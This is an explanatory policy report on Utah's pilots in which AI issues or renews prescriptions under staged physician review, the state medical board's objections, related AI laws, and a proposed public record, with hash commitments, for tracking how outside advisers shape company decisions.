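Utah is testing an arrangement in which doctors' decisions on individual cases determine how much autonomy an AI product has. In October 2026, the state approved a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It is for adults without severe acne, and the AI can choose only from approved topical treatments.

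The doctors' checks loosen in three stages, but published accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's pilot. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a general model for such pilots, which requires a second physician in the first stage but less frequent reviews after that.

| Stage | Nolla's pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology | The state's general model |
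|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews them daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians review a sample of at least 10% every month |

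Under the state's model, a product can leave the first stage only if it agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never fails to stop when it should. A physician's disagreement blocks that prescription, and enough disagreements keep the AI under full supervision, which gives the physicians real power over deployment without a vote.

The test is imprecise if it covers few cases. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. In a test of 100 prescriptions, a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would fail to reach the 95% mark about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would wrongly pass about 29% of the time. The state wants results from hundreds of cases, which would make both errors rarer. The reviewers' independence also matters, and ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team overseeing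 the pilot.

Utah's medical board got a regular role in reviewing such pilots only after it complained. In an earlier pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April 2026 that it had learned of this pilot only after it went live, and recommended suspending it immediately.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot, because a physician was still approving every renewal. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. It reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited its comments on future proposals.

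The Utah Medical Board ratified its letter unanimously in May (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). According to the June *Meeting Minutes* (2026), board member James Sutton complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board the same month, urging it to press for strong safeguards.

The state has since tightened Doctronic's terms. Originally the AI could qualify for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, so a long run of blood pressure renewals could have helped it qualify for antidepressants too. Now it needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

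The board's request for a suspension counts as "no change found". The new terms are a "change with rival causes", because they followed the board's complaint but other clinicians and the pilot's own data could also explain them. The board's new role in reviews comes close to a "documented change". The state now presents proposals to a working group that the board set up, and Nolla worked with the board before its launch. The state had offered the board more involvement by email before its reply, so the formal letter may not be the only cause. The board changed a government's procedure, which affected a company's plans only indirectly.

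The board's workload is also heavy. In its slides, the state asks the 14 members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### What AI laws require

Utah could set these conditions because state law restricts who may prescribe, so Nolla needed the state's permission. Developers of general models face no comparable requirement to consult a profession, including under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so an occupation's lost income doesn't count.

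The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and doesn't require companies to consult professions before releasing a model. Companies that sign its copyright chapter have to provide a contact point where copyright owners, such as newspapers, can complain about how the company copied their work. The chapter also encourages companies to talk with copyright owners about technical standards for opting out of training. The safety chapter mentions dialogue with affected groups as one way to monitor a model already on the market.

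### The least a company could publish

A company could publish a one-page record that lets others check its claims about advisers' influence. It could wait until after the launch to protect its secrets. A record for the court transcription software might look like this.

| What the record contains | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| The plan before the consultation, with its date | 12 January: the software issues final transcripts unsigned, starting in May |
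| Who gave advice, who chose them and what they received | Two court reporters, chosen by their association, for a fixed fee |
| Each recommendation, in the advisers' words | "A certified reporter should sign every transcript." "Wait until September." |
| The decision on each point, with a reason | Signature accepted on 3 March; delay refused because courts had already scheduled training for May |
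| Other known pressures | On 20 February, the state's judges said they would reject unsigned transcripts |
| The advisers' reply | They think the training could have moved |

The first four entries show what changed. The fifth keeps the company from claiming too much, since the judges' announcement makes the signature a "change with rival causes". A company's lawyers may not want to list every pressure, but they have little reason to object to listing lawsuits and official statements that are already public. If the company gives a bad reason or leaves out a recommendation, the advisers can tell readers in their reply.

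The dated plan is the entry outsiders most often lack, and a company can prove the plan's date without revealing its contents early. A cryptographic hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document. The company can post the string in January and the plan after the launch. Anyone can then run the function on the plan and check that the two strings match.

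The company should add random characters to the plan before hashing it, or outsiders could guess the wording of a short plan and test their guesses. It should also post only one string for each consultation. Otherwise it could prepare several plans and later reveal the one that made its advisers look most influential.

A company could still write a harsh plan that it never meant to follow, so that it can appear to give way. Advisers can make this trick harder by asking to see the work already under way. If the January plan leaves transcripts unsigned but engineers have been building a signature page since November, the company had probably already decided to require signatures.
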